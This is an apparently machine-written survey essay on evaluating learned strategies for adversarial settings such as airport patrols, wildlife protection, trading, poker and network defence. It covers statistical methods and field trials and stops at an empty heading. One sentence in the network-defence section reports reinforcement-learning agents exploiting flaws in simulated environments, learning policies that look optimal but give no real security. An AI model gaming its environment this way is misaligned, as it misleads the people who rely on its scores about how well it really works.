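# Evaluating Learned Strategies When Real Performance Cannot Be Measured

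## What it takes to measure a strategy, and what real settings lack

Some AI systems learn strategies for contests against thinking opponents. Researchers have built such systems, or are trying to, for security patrols, military planning, negotiation, trading and the defence of computer networks. A learned strategy comes from training, on data or through play, rather than being written by a person. Evaluating it means finding out how well it would do in its intended contest. This is routine for board games, but in most of the other settings nobody can do it directly, so people rely on indirect methods such as simulators, wargames and expert review.

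Two programs illustrate the difference. KataGo learned to play the board game Go by playing against itself on computers that volunteers lend to the project. Since November 2020, those computers have played more than 106 million training games and 2.1 million rating games, which compare versions of the program. The rating games reveal when a new version is weaker, and playing them uses only some electricity.

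ARMOR, which went into use at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, schedules vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Its schedules also face an opponent, someone planning an attack. But years may pass without an attack, attackers deterred by the patrols do not report it, and the police cannot observe the same month both with and without the program. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, considered switching such a system on and off on different days and called the idea "at best impractical and at worst unethical". ARMOR computes its schedules from a mathematical model of attackers rather than learning them, but a learned schedule would be hard to evaluate for the same reasons.

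### The vocabulary

The terms come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A strategy is a rule for what to do in every situation that may arise. A strategy that involves chance is called a mixed strategy. ARMOR's output is a mixed strategy because the police draw their checkpoints at random, with heavier weights on more important targets. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero, so whatever one player wins the other loses. A best response is the strategy that has the highest payoff against a given strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone.

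Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. In equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time, and each expects 0. Now take a player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper always, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and so earns 0.25 a round. That 0.25 is the rock-lover's exploitability: how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, beyond what it would get in equilibrium. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the definition for two-player zero-sum games, which in words is:

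exploitability of s = (opponent's best-response payoff against s) − (opponent's equilibrium payoff)

An equilibrium strategy in such a game has an exploitability of zero. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) explains that for any other strategy, exploitability bounds the player's worst losses. Nobody can compute it exactly in large games, because finding the best response means going through the whole tree of possible play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) set out to get around this problem in *Approximate Exploitability*.

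Self-play, KataGo's method, is training in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself.

### A value needs an opponent and an environment

The value of a strategy s is its expected payoff, and the full way to write it is

V(s; opponents, environment)

The environment includes the rules, everything else the players do not control, and the mix of situations in which s must act. We can measure how good a strategy is only after specifying both terms after the semicolon, so it has no value "in general". For example, the rock-lover earns −0.25 a round against an opponent who always plays paper, +0.25 against one who always plays scissors, and 0 against one who always plays rock.

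In some games this hardly matters. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each player has a single rating and the result between two players is the difference of their ratings. A player who does better than another against one opponent then does better against all of them. In cyclic games, such as rock-paper-scissors, wins against some opponents come with losses against others. They proved that every game of the kind they study splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other. Where the cyclic part is large, we may want a system to get stronger, "but against whom is unclear". Self-play can fail in such games because it depends on each version that beats its predecessor also beating everything its predecessor beat. Testing against a limited set of opponents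 can mislead an evaluator in the same way. For example, someone who had only seen rock play paper would conclude that paper is the better move.

Exploitability doesn't require choosing a particular opponent, because it measures a strategy against the worst possible one. But its guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. Wellman and colleagues use the textbook case of two people choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Both want to go together, but one gets 3 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, and the other gets the reverse. Going to Bach together is an equilibrium, and so is going to Stravinsky together. If each person plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer, they end up at different concerts and both get 0. Negotiation and diplomacy also mostly involve a mix of shared and conflicting interests, so playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a good result there.

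The environment matters as much as the opponent. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested trading agents that run on large language models, and for comparison tracked a portfolio that held 56 large US stocks in equal weights. It returned 40.1% in 2020, lost 12.4% in 2022 and gained 11.4% between January and November 2026. The rule never changed. (The 2020 figure also flatters it, because the list consists of companies that went on to stay large.)

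### What a board game supplies

Five things make V measurable in a game like Go. The rules are exact, so a computer can reproduce the environment without error. The players agree on the score. Anyone can replay the game as often as they like, opponents are available, and losing does no harm.

Generals.io, an online game in which armies move on a grid under fog, shows how much this helps. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) wrote their own simulator of the game and replayed 10,000 ranked games from the live server in it. The simulated board matched the real one on every cell of every turn. The simulator ran more than 40 million turns a second on a single graphics processor. A win scored 1 and a loss −1. For opponents, the finished agent had a public ladder, where it played over a thousand rated games, and the two strongest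 human players, whom it beat 189–67 and 32–18.

Almost no setting outside recreational games comes with such a description. Wellman and colleagues judge that writing down a full game model has proved feasible only for artificial games or highly stylised versions of real situations. In *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games*, Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti (2019) cite complex military settings and online auctions as cases where nobody can write a formula for the payoffs and analysts must get noisy estimates from a simulator.

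### Where the conditions fail

In airport security, the payoffs in ARMOR's model are estimates from security experts. Attempted attacks are rare, and some go unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many weapons people have smuggled past the checkpoints. An airport can also run only one schedule at a time. Researchers can recruit volunteers to play the attacker in a laboratory, but they come from a different population than the people who attack airports.

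War planning has the same problems on a larger scale, and it already uses AI. In August 2026 NATO announced that its Maven Smart System, software that supports commanders' awareness and decisions, had reached full operational capability, according to M.L.R. Smith's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). AI systems can also generate courses of action, which are plan options stating who does what, when and with which resources. Smith defines strategy as the calculation of how ends relate to means, in pursuit of political objectives and under uncertainty. This definition is looser than a game theorist's complete rule, and it makes a strategy's score depend on what the government wanted. The real war happens only once, so the plans the commander rejected are never tested in it.

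In diplomacy, negotiators can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules, and the range of possible proposals has no limit, as Pozniak and Sania (2026) observe in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*. States keep their preferences partly private and deliberately misrepresent them, so an evaluator is working against people who want to hide the truth. There is also no single score for success, because a government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own survival at home. Pozniak and Sania call defining success "partly a political act". A state also cannot beta-test a system in the middle of a crisis.

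Trading is closer to a game because it gives a daily score in money. But each trading day happens only once, so a model released next year can never trade the same days as this year's models. An evaluator can replay old prices, but the other traders in a replay can't react to the model's trades, and the model may have memorized the period. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements.

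In network defence, real attackers do not wait for the defender to move, and the defender never reaches a definitive win, as Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They score defenders by the number of machines an intruder controls at the worst moment of each time step, which they can do because their simulators store the state of every machine. The owner of a real network lacks this ground truth, an independent record of the real result against which to check a judgement. Even in simulation, a score can be unclear. CAGE Challenge 4, a public contest for defending agents, ranks entries by average reward, but *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) found that the contest's simulator deducts a point for certain Restore commands, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the documentation. The same paper reports no known defender in production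 whose responses came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, so there is no field record to consult instead.

| Setting | Exact rules | Agreed score | Replays | Opponents for testing | Cost of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Unlimited | Plentiful | None |
| Airport security | No | Experts' estimates | None | Volunteers, mock attackers | Lives |
| War planning | No | Depends on political aims | None | Colleagues playing the enemy | Lives, territory |
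| Diplomacy | No, and parties can change them | No | None | Stand-ins | Sometimes irreversible |
| Trading | Mostly | Money, with luck mixed in | Past prices only | The live market, each day once | Money |
| Network defence | No | No winning state | In simulators | Scripted or hired attackers | Outages, stolen data |
| Fraud detection | No | Mostly | Past transactions | Real fraudsters, constantly | Limited per case |

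### Fraud detection as the easier case

Fraud detection can be evaluated far better than airport security, even though fraudsters also adapt, companies also guard their data, and deterrence is just as hard to measure. Taylor and colleagues give four reasons. People can usually tell afterwards which alarms were false and which frauds were missed. Companies hold large amounts of data on known attacks. Fraud attacks are much more frequent than terrorist attacks. And a company can run several detection methods on the same live data at once, whereas an airport has to pick one schedule.

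The last reason probably matters more than it seems. A completed card payment stays the same whichever program reads it, so analysts can test two programs on identical cases. But a patrol schedule changes what the attacker does, so the attack that would have happened under the other schedule never takes place. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, adds that analysts can label a set of transactions once and compare any number of models with those labels, and that the company can count the money it saved. A thinking opponent alone, then, does not make a strategy unmeasurable.

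### Three difficulties that people run together

"We can't measure it" may mean that nobody ever observes the result. Deterrence is the standard example. To measure it, one would have to know how many attacks patrols prevented, and no record of that exists. The payoff of a treaty offer that nobody made is also unobserved. Collecting more of the usual data does not help in either case.

It may also mean that the result can be observed but is too rare or too noisy to judge the strategy by. Suppose an airport suffers a serious attack once in ten years on average, at random times. Even if a new schedule has no effect, there is a 37% chance of ten years without an attack, and about a 5% chance of thirty. In trading, the problem is noise. Wang ran the same model twice, changing only the random seed, and the two runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and the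 worst model of 2026 was 8.7 points. For the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by volatility, the typical run had a 95% interval 3.9 units wide, while investors commonly regard a ratio above 1 as good. In principle, more runs and more days would narrow these ranges.

The judge may also be weaker than the player. Huyen compares this to a student having to mark the teacher's solution. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sae Dol, now known as Move 37, that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. The commentators could correct themselves because the game had a result, though the result showed only that Move 37 belonged to a winning game. There may have been a better move.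 A staff officer who thinks an AI's course of action is a blunder has no such result to check against. The plan may never run, and if it does, many other things will also affect the outcome.

A weak judge does little harm where results are plentiful, because a Go program's wins show its strength without anyone's opinion. Weak judges are dangerous when a superhuman system, one stronger than the best people under the conditions tested, works in a setting where results are missing or scarce. Evaluators must then rely almost entirely on human opinion, which is least reliable when the system is stronger than the people judging it.

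### What each substitute replaces

Most of the methods that people use instead replace the real opponent, environment, mix of situations or outcome. Matches and automated searches for an opponent that beats the strategy replace the real adversary with other players. Simulators replace the environment. Held-out scenarios, which are test cases that developers keep away from training and tuning, replace the mix of situations that will come up in real use. In wargames, colleagues play the enemy and an adjudicator's ruling replaces the outcome, while expert review and consistency checks use no outcome at all. Field records replace none of the four, so they are fully exposed to the problems of rare, noisy and unobserved results.

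A substitute's weaknesses lie in whatever it replaced, so evaluators can look for them there. A simulated network needs simulated office workers as well as simulated attackers. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that without simulated workers, the defender may learn to keep intruders out in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, describes agents that exploit flaws in the simulated environment and learn policies that look optimal but provide no real security. More runs in the same simulator would not expose either fault, because both come from the simulator itself.

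## What outcomes in the field can show

The most direct way to evaluate a strategy is to use it and record what happens. This tests the strategy under real conditions, but the record is sparse and noisy, and it covers only the strategy in use at the time.

### Ten quiet years

Take again the airport that suffers a serious attack once in ten years on average. It adopts a new patrol schedule, and ten years pass without an attack. If attacks arrive independently at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

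P(no attacks) = e^(−λn)

Under the old rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of ten quiet years is e^(−1), or 0.37. If the new schedule has halved the rate, the chance is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. A quiet decade is 1.65 times as likely if the schedule halved the rate as if it did nothing. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end the decade about 62% confident that the schedule halved the rate.

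It would take about sixty years without an attack for the evidence to favour the halved rate over the old one by 20 to 1. After ten such years, the evidence would favour even a perfect schedule, one that stopped every attack, by only 2.7 to 1. Exactly one attack in ten years has a probability of 0.37 under the old rate and 0.30 under the halved rate, so it would count against the schedule by only about 1.2 to 1, although a public inquiry would probably treat it as proof of failure.

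The same formula gives an upper bound on the attack rate. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 and solving for λ gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound after n years without an attack. After ten such years the bound is 0.3 attacks a year, three times the rate before the schedule began, so a decade without attacks doesn't rule out that the schedule made attacks more frequent. The bound falls to the old rate only after thirty years without an attack.

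Pooling data from ten airports over one year gives as many airport-years as watching one airport for ten, but treating the two as equivalent assumes that attacks at different airports are independent. Attackers choose their targets, so one airport may be quiet because its patrols sent them to another. Watching for longer is also unreliable, because over thirty years the attackers and their weapons will change, and the airport will probably replace the schedule several times.

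### Attacks that never happen

A patrol can succeed by catching an attacker or by discouraging one from coming. The number of attacks that it deters is

attacks deterred = attacks without the patrol − attacks with the patrol

Only the last of these numbers is observable. The number of attacks that would have happened without the patrol is a counterfactual. The count from earlier years can stand in for it only if nothing else that affects attackers has changed.

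Arrest counts don't reliably show whether a patrol has improved. Suppose 200 people a day ride a train line without paying and inspectors catch 10% of them, for 20 captures. A better patrol catches 20%, and as word spreads, the number of fare dodgers falls to 80. Captures drop to 16 even though the patrol now catches a larger share of fare dodgers and deters more people from trying. A rise in captures is just as ambiguous, and so is the number of firearms that screeners find at airport checkpoints.

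When offences are frequent, researchers can sometimes measure deterrence by finding a place where patrols changed for an unrelated reason. *Deterrence and fare evasion* (Clarke, Contre and Petrossian, 2010) used such a case in Edmonton, Canada. The city's transit security staff had served only its light rail until 2005, when the city had them cover the buses as well, which meant fewer ticket checks. The checks fell because of a decision about buses, not a change in fare evasion, so this was a natural experiment on deterrence. The method also needs many offences to count, so a city that cut its counter-terrorism patrols in the same way could learn nothing for decades because attacks are rare.

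### Taking the luck out of poker

When results are frequent but noisy, statistical methods can remove some of the noise. The best of these methods come from poker. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). Professionals consider that a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016, *AIVAT*).

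Their method, the action-informed value assessment tool, starts from a simple idea. Suppose a player gets good cards half the time and bad cards the other half, and wins 3 chips with the good cards and loses 1 with the bad ones. The player's true value is 1 chip a hand, but the results swing between +3 and −1. An analyst now guesses that good cards are worth +2 and bad cards −2, and corrects each result as follows:

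adjusted result = result − (guessed value of the cards dealt − average guessed value over all deals)

The average guess is 0, so the analyst subtracts 2 from the good-card hands and adds 2 to the bad-card hands. Both results become 1. With poorer guesses, say +0.5 and −0.5, the adjusted results are 2.5 and −0.5. They still average 1, but more of the variation remains. The corrections average zero whatever the guesses are, so bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Statisticians call this technique a control variate.

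Earlier methods corrected for the cards in this way. AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices. A good poker player bluffs at random and may happen to bluff at a bad moment. Because the program's strategy gives the probability of each action, analysts can correct for these choices as they do for the cards. The opponent can't see the program's private cards, so the opponent would have acted the same way if the program had held different cards and bet identically. One real hand therefore provides information about many hypothetical ones. AIVAT averages over them, weighting each by how likely the program was to hold those cards and play them that way.

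Burch and colleagues tried this on a million hands between two programs. The standard deviation of a single hand's result fell by 68%, from about 26 chips to about 8. Since the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, reaching the same conclusion takes about a tenth as many hands.

Correcting for luck removes more noise when the guessing function is better. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested the poker program DeepStack against 33 professionals over 44,852 hands, and used the program's own estimates of hand values for the correction. This reduced the standard deviation by 85%. DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the adjusted figure was 486, so it had been slightly lucky. The raw result was a little over 4 standard deviations from zero, and the adjusted one was more than 20. The adjusted results were also precise enough to assess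 DeepStack's play against individual opponents. Of the 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, DeepStack beat 10 by a statistically significant margin.

The correction can even reverse a conclusion. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost overall in an experiment against five humans, but AIVAT showed that it was superhuman. Kim and Sandholm (2026) describe this case in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* and then show how badly the method can fail. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the guesses don't depend on the results. Kim and Sandholm fitted the guesses to the same 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment that they were evaluating, using the version of the method that corrects only for the cards. When they fitted for low variance, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible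 because one player's winnings are another's losses. When they fitted for significance, they could get p-values below 10^(−1300) both for the conclusion that Pluribus had won and for the conclusion that it had lost. Analysts therefore have to fix the guessing function before they see the data.

All these corrections need probabilities. In poker, the rules determine the chance of every card, and a program's strategy determines the chance of every action it takes. In trading, nobody knows how likely yesterday's price movement was, so nobody can work out how much of a profit was luck.

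A patrol program partly meets the requirement. ARMOR, the scheduler at Los Angeles airport, chooses checkpoints at random, using probabilities it has computed. An attacker who doesn't know where the checkpoints are that morning will come regardless of the draw. If the draw had a 40% chance of covering the road he took, analysts could score the schedule at 0.4 for that attack, whether or not a checkpoint was there. This would remove the draw's luck from the score, but they would still have only one attack to analyse.

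### Reusing an old record

Running a new strategy for real may be slow or dangerous, so analysts would like to estimate its value from records of the old one. The standard method is importance weighting. It counts each recorded decision more heavily if the new strategy would have made it more often, and less heavily if it would have made it less often:

estimated value of new strategy = average of (w × payoff), where w = new(a | s) / old(a | s)

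Here new(a | s) is the probability that the new strategy takes action a in situation s, and old(a | s) is the same probability for the old strategy.

Take a situation with two actions. The old strategy chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the new strategy swaps these. Each record of B gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each record of A a weight of 1/9. Suppose A always pays 1 and B always pays 2. In 100 records there will be about 90 of A and 10 of B, and the estimate is

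(90 × 1/9 × 1 + 10 × 9 × 2) / 100 = 1.9

This is exactly what the new strategy would earn, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. Nobody had to run it.

The trouble starts when a strategy makes several decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. Over ten such decisions, a record in which the old strategy happened to choose B every time has a weight of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. The new strategy would produce that sequence 35% of the time, while the old one produces it once in ten billion tries. A realistic record will not contain it at all. The estimate then rests on whichever few records happen to have large weights, and one more record can change it completely. By a common rule of thumb, it takes about 1.2 billion records of the old strategy to give as much information as a single record of the new one. (Scoring many candidate strategies on one record and keeping the best adds an upward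 bias on top of this.)

The method fails if the new strategy takes an action that the old one never took. The weight would have a zero in the denominator, but in practice no error message appears, because there is no record of the action to weight. If the new strategy takes an untried action C 30% of the time, the sum leaves out that 30%, whether C works very well or very badly. The method therefore requires what statisticians call coverage, which means that the old strategy must have had some chance of doing everything the new one does.

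Real security records often lack coverage. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) points out that rangers' logs of the snares they find omit both the snares they walked past and poaching in places they did not visit at the right time. There are few other sources, since animals cannot report the crime. Rangers have never patrolled many parts of the parks. They also choose their routes by judgement, so nobody recorded the probabilities that the formula needs. A randomised scheduler like ARMOR at least has those probabilities, so its records would be easier to reuse.

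### When the opponent reacts

Importance weighting can evaluate play against an opponent without any knowledge of that opponent. The probability of a complete record is the product of the probabilities of our own choices, the opponent's choices, and the chance events. Dividing the probability under the new strategy by the probability under the old one cancels the opponent's part and the chance part, leaving only our own. Burch and colleagues use the same cancellation when they average over hidden cards. Kim and Sandholm note that this kind of estimate is well suited to strategies nobody has played, though with only partial information it is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

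The cancellation is valid only if the opponent follows the same strategy in both cases. The opponent can still respond to moves during the game, because those responses are part of one fixed strategy. But if the opponent learns that the defender has changed strategy and then changes too, the estimate will be wrong.

Estimates based on field records can be badly wrong when attackers adapt to the guard's schedule. For example, an airport has two gates and one guard, who stands at the north gate 90% of the time and at the south gate 10%. Attackers have noticed, so they always use the south gate, and the guard catches 10% of them. Analysts use the record of 100 attacks to evaluate the reverse schedule, with the guard at the south gate 90% of the time. They give each of the 10 captures a weight of 9, because the new schedule puts the guard at the south gate nine times as often, and estimate a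 capture rate of 90%. When the airport adopts the new schedule, the attackers notice and move to the north gate, and the guard still catches only 10% of them.

A schedule that splits the guard's time evenly would score only 50% on the same record. But it would catch 50% of attacks whichever gate the attackers chose, so it is the better schedule against anyone who can watch and adapt. More data would have made the analysts more confident in the wrong ranking, because the additional attacks would also have been at the south gate.

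The main reason to run a field trial is to see how live opponents react to the new strategy. A trial can show this only if it lasts long enough for them to notice the change and respond.

### Patrols on the Los Angeles Metro

*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes three trials of a patrol scheduler on the Los Angeles Metro, run with the county sheriff's department. The scheduler computes randomised patrols from game-theoretic models of the offender, one each for fare evasion, terrorism and crime. As with ARMOR, the strategies are calculated rather than learned, but the same trial design could test a learned schedule.

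The fare evasion trial lasted 21 weekdays. Each day a team of two officers patrolled a line of 22 stations for up to two hours. They followed the game-theoretic schedule on 11 days and a schedule drawn uniformly at random on the other 10. They could adjust the random schedule in real time using their own knowledge of the situation. The game-theoretic schedules led to 15.52 captures per 30 minutes of patrolling and the adjusted random ones to 9.55, a statistically significant difference.

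Three weeks were enough because fare dodgers are common, an officer can tell on the spot whether a passenger has paid, and officers can follow one schedule on some days and another on the rest, all on the same line. The comparison was also fairly demanding because the officers could improve on the random schedule. But the trial counted captures, and the Metro presumably cares more about how many people pay. One team working two hours a day for three weeks is also unlikely to have changed many passengers' habits. The result is good evidence that the schedule finds fare dodgers who aren't expecting it, but little evidence of how many would start buying tickets.

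The counterterrorism trial had no attackers to catch, so it relied on observers' ratings of security. In a full-scale exercise, 80 officers in 23 teams protected 10 stations over eight hours. Every half hour, observers at each station rated their agreement with 12 statements about the level of security. The game-theoretic schedules scored higher than the human-made ones on 11 of the 12 statements. However, the officers used the human-made schedules in the first half of the exercise and the game-theoretic ones in the second, after a debriefing, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Observers' impressions of security may also have little to do with whether the officers would stop a terrorist.

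The crime trial was even smaller. Over two days, two teams of two officers patrolled 14 stations for two hours a day, issued 5 citations and made 2 arrests. Delle Fave and colleagues take this as a sign that the schedules would work in practice. But the trial had no comparison schedule, so its results mainly show that officers could follow the plan.

### Looking for snares

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) learns from rangers' past records to predict where poachers will be active, then plans patrols from those predictions. Several of its field tests are controlled experiments, and the experiments improved noticeably from one to the next.

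In the earliest field test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda that the model rated as poaching hotspots and that rangers had seldom visited. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), they found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91% of historical months. But *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) calls the test inconclusive because it had no control group, so rangers might have found as much in any two neglected areas.

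Gholami and Ford (2017), in *Taking It for a Test Drive*, made the missing comparison in the same park. They selected 27 areas of nine square kilometres each, 5 that the model rated high risk and 22 that it rated low risk. They didn't tell the rangers which was which, since rangers who expect snares may look harder. Over five months, the rangers walked about 450 kilometres and made 15 snare sightings in the high-risk areas and 4 in the low-risk ones. The high-risk areas had more than ten times as many sightings per kilometre walked.

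That ratio overstates the evidence because snares cluster. A poacher who sets one tends to set several, so the 15 sightings in high-risk areas are not independent. They all came from two of the five high-risk areas, and three of the 22 low-risk areas also had snares. If we count areas instead of sightings, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable about 22% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then ran tests in two more parks, Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They used three risk levels, again hid them from the rangers, and chose areas with little past patrolling. Patrolling these areas directly addresses the coverage problem because rangers collect the missing records. The results below combine both Murchison trials (November 2017 to March 2018) and give the earlier Srepok trial (December 2018 to January 2019). The last column is calculated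 from the published counts and distances.

| Park | Predicted risk | Cells with poaching / cells patrolled | Share | Distance patrolled | Cells with poaching per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | High | 23 / 54 | 43% | 269 km | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls | Medium | 12 / 55 | 22% | 115 km | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls | Low | 3 / 23 | 13% | 58 km | 5.2 |
| Srepok | High | 14 / 42 | 33% | 104 km | 13.5 |
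| Srepok | Medium | 5 / 40 | 13% | 111 km | 4.5 |
| Srepok | Low | 0 / 36 | 0% | 84 km | 0 |

Judged by the share of one-square-kilometre cells where rangers found snares, the model ranked the risk levels correctly in both parks, and the differences were statistically significant. But in Murchison Falls the rangers walked about twice as far per cell in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones, even though nobody had told them the ratings, and rangers who walk farther find more snares. Per kilometre walked, they found snares in more cells in the medium-risk areas than in the high-risk ones. That measure isn't quite fair either, because a cell counts only once however many snares it holds, so extra walking there adds distance without raising the count. The Srepok result is more convincing because the rangers' effort was similar at all three risk levels and the ranking is the same by either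 measure.

The rangers at Srepok also removed more than a thousand snares in the first month, compared with the usual two or three hundred. This is impressive, and good for the animals, but it's a comparison with the past. The sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and during the test they were sent to places they had tended to neglect.

These trials worked because snares are plentiful and stay in place until someone finds them, and because rangers can search many areas in the same month. The trials tested the predictions but did not measure whether PAWS patrols reduced poaching, or whether poachers moved once rangers began patrolling new places. The model includes the previous period's patrols as a possible deterrent, which is a way to anticipate such moves but does not show whether they happened.

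There is much less evidence for the patrol plans themselves. Xu and colleagues report that plans which allow for uncertainty in the predictions increase snare detection by 30% on average. That number comes from scoring the plans with the model's own predictions, not from snares found in the field. *AI for Social Impact* describes a successful test of planned patrols in Malaysia, where rangers found multiple signs of human and animal activity. This shows that the routes led to useful places, but not that they were better than the routes rangers would have picked.

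### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used a randomised trial to measure how AI advice affected small businesses, even though running one involves competitors, uncertain results and many decisions with no clear right answer. The participants were 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs whose businesses ranged from fast-food joints to poultry farms. Half got access through WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the other half got a standard business guide. About 80% of the entrepreneurs had never used generative AI before, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

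The trial's design addresses several problems that defeat evaluation elsewhere. Otis and colleagues surveyed each business three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and combined weekly and monthly revenues and profits into one index, which reduced the noise. They randomly assigned the adviser among owners of the same gender with similar past performance, so other influences on profits should have been about equal in both groups. The comparison group received a guide partly because people who receive help may report better results out of politeness. If both groups did so equally, the effect would cancel out. Dropout had little effect on the results because 97% of participants completed all four later surveys.

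On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. This interval rules out gains of around 0.5 standard deviations, which earlier studies had found for AI help with writing and customer support, but it is consistent with a modest benefit like that of ordinary business training.

The average masked a difference between weaker and stronger businesses, which the team had planned in advance to look for. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing worse than the median lost 0.09 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to −0.03), while the others gained 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38). In money terms, the weaker businesses fell by nearly 10% and the stronger ones rose by about 15%, although the gain could still be chance. A field record without a control group would very likely have missed the harm, because a further 10%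 loss at a struggling shop would not seem unusual.

The reason the weaker businesses lost out is less certain. In the 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that weaker performers had asked for help with harder problems. In the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they found that neither the questions nor the advice seemed to explain the difference, and attributed it to which advice the entrepreneurs chose to follow. Access to the adviser was randomised, but the entrepreneurs decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, so the estimate of the effect is much more secure than any explanation of it.

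Randomisation was also possible because the study had 640 separate businesses, each with its own profits. A government facing one negotiation, or an army fighting one war, has nothing to randomise. Competitors probably rarely had reason to respond, since the few hundred advised businesses were scattered across Kenya. This made the effect easier to measure, but some of the stronger businesses' gains may have come from customers who would otherwise have gone to a nearby competitor. Those gains could shrink or disappear if that competitor had the same adviser.

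## Matches against other players and the ratings built on them

Evaluators can test a strategy in matches against other strategies when it isn't safe to try it in the field. Matches give quick, unambiguous results, and evaluators can usually run more of them if they need more data. But the opponents are only stand-ins for the real adversary.

### From results to a rating

Most developers summarise match results as Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players. Every player has a rating r, and the ratings predict how often player i will beat player j:

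P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Only the difference between the two ratings matters. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each game both players' ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − prediction)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ratings settle once each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Two very different sets of results can therefore produce identical ratings, as long as each player has the same number of wins in both.

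Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts 50% for every pairing. More games wouldn't correct these predictions, because each player's total wins already match the total Elo predicts.

Such cycles occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of AlphaGo and an earlier Go program called Zen. The AlphaGo version with a value network won 70% of its games against the version with a policy network. The policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

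Elo can also fit badly when there is no cycle. Its formula requires the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), to add up from one pairing to the next. If X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats a weak player W 95% of the time, then X should beat W 98% of the time. But X may be a cautious player who does well against strong opponents but is slow to punish weak ones, and so beats W only 80% of the time. The ratings then depend on how many players like W are in the pool. If every pair plays equally often, X leads Y by 72 points when there is one W, but Y leads X by 124 points when there are ten. In the second case, Elo predicts that X will win only 33% of its games against Y, although X still wins 70% of them.

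Training a program produces many nearly identical versions of it, so pools full of copies are common. Some training methods use Elo ratings to choose which versions to develop further, so a distorted rating affects the next generation too.

### Repairing the ratings

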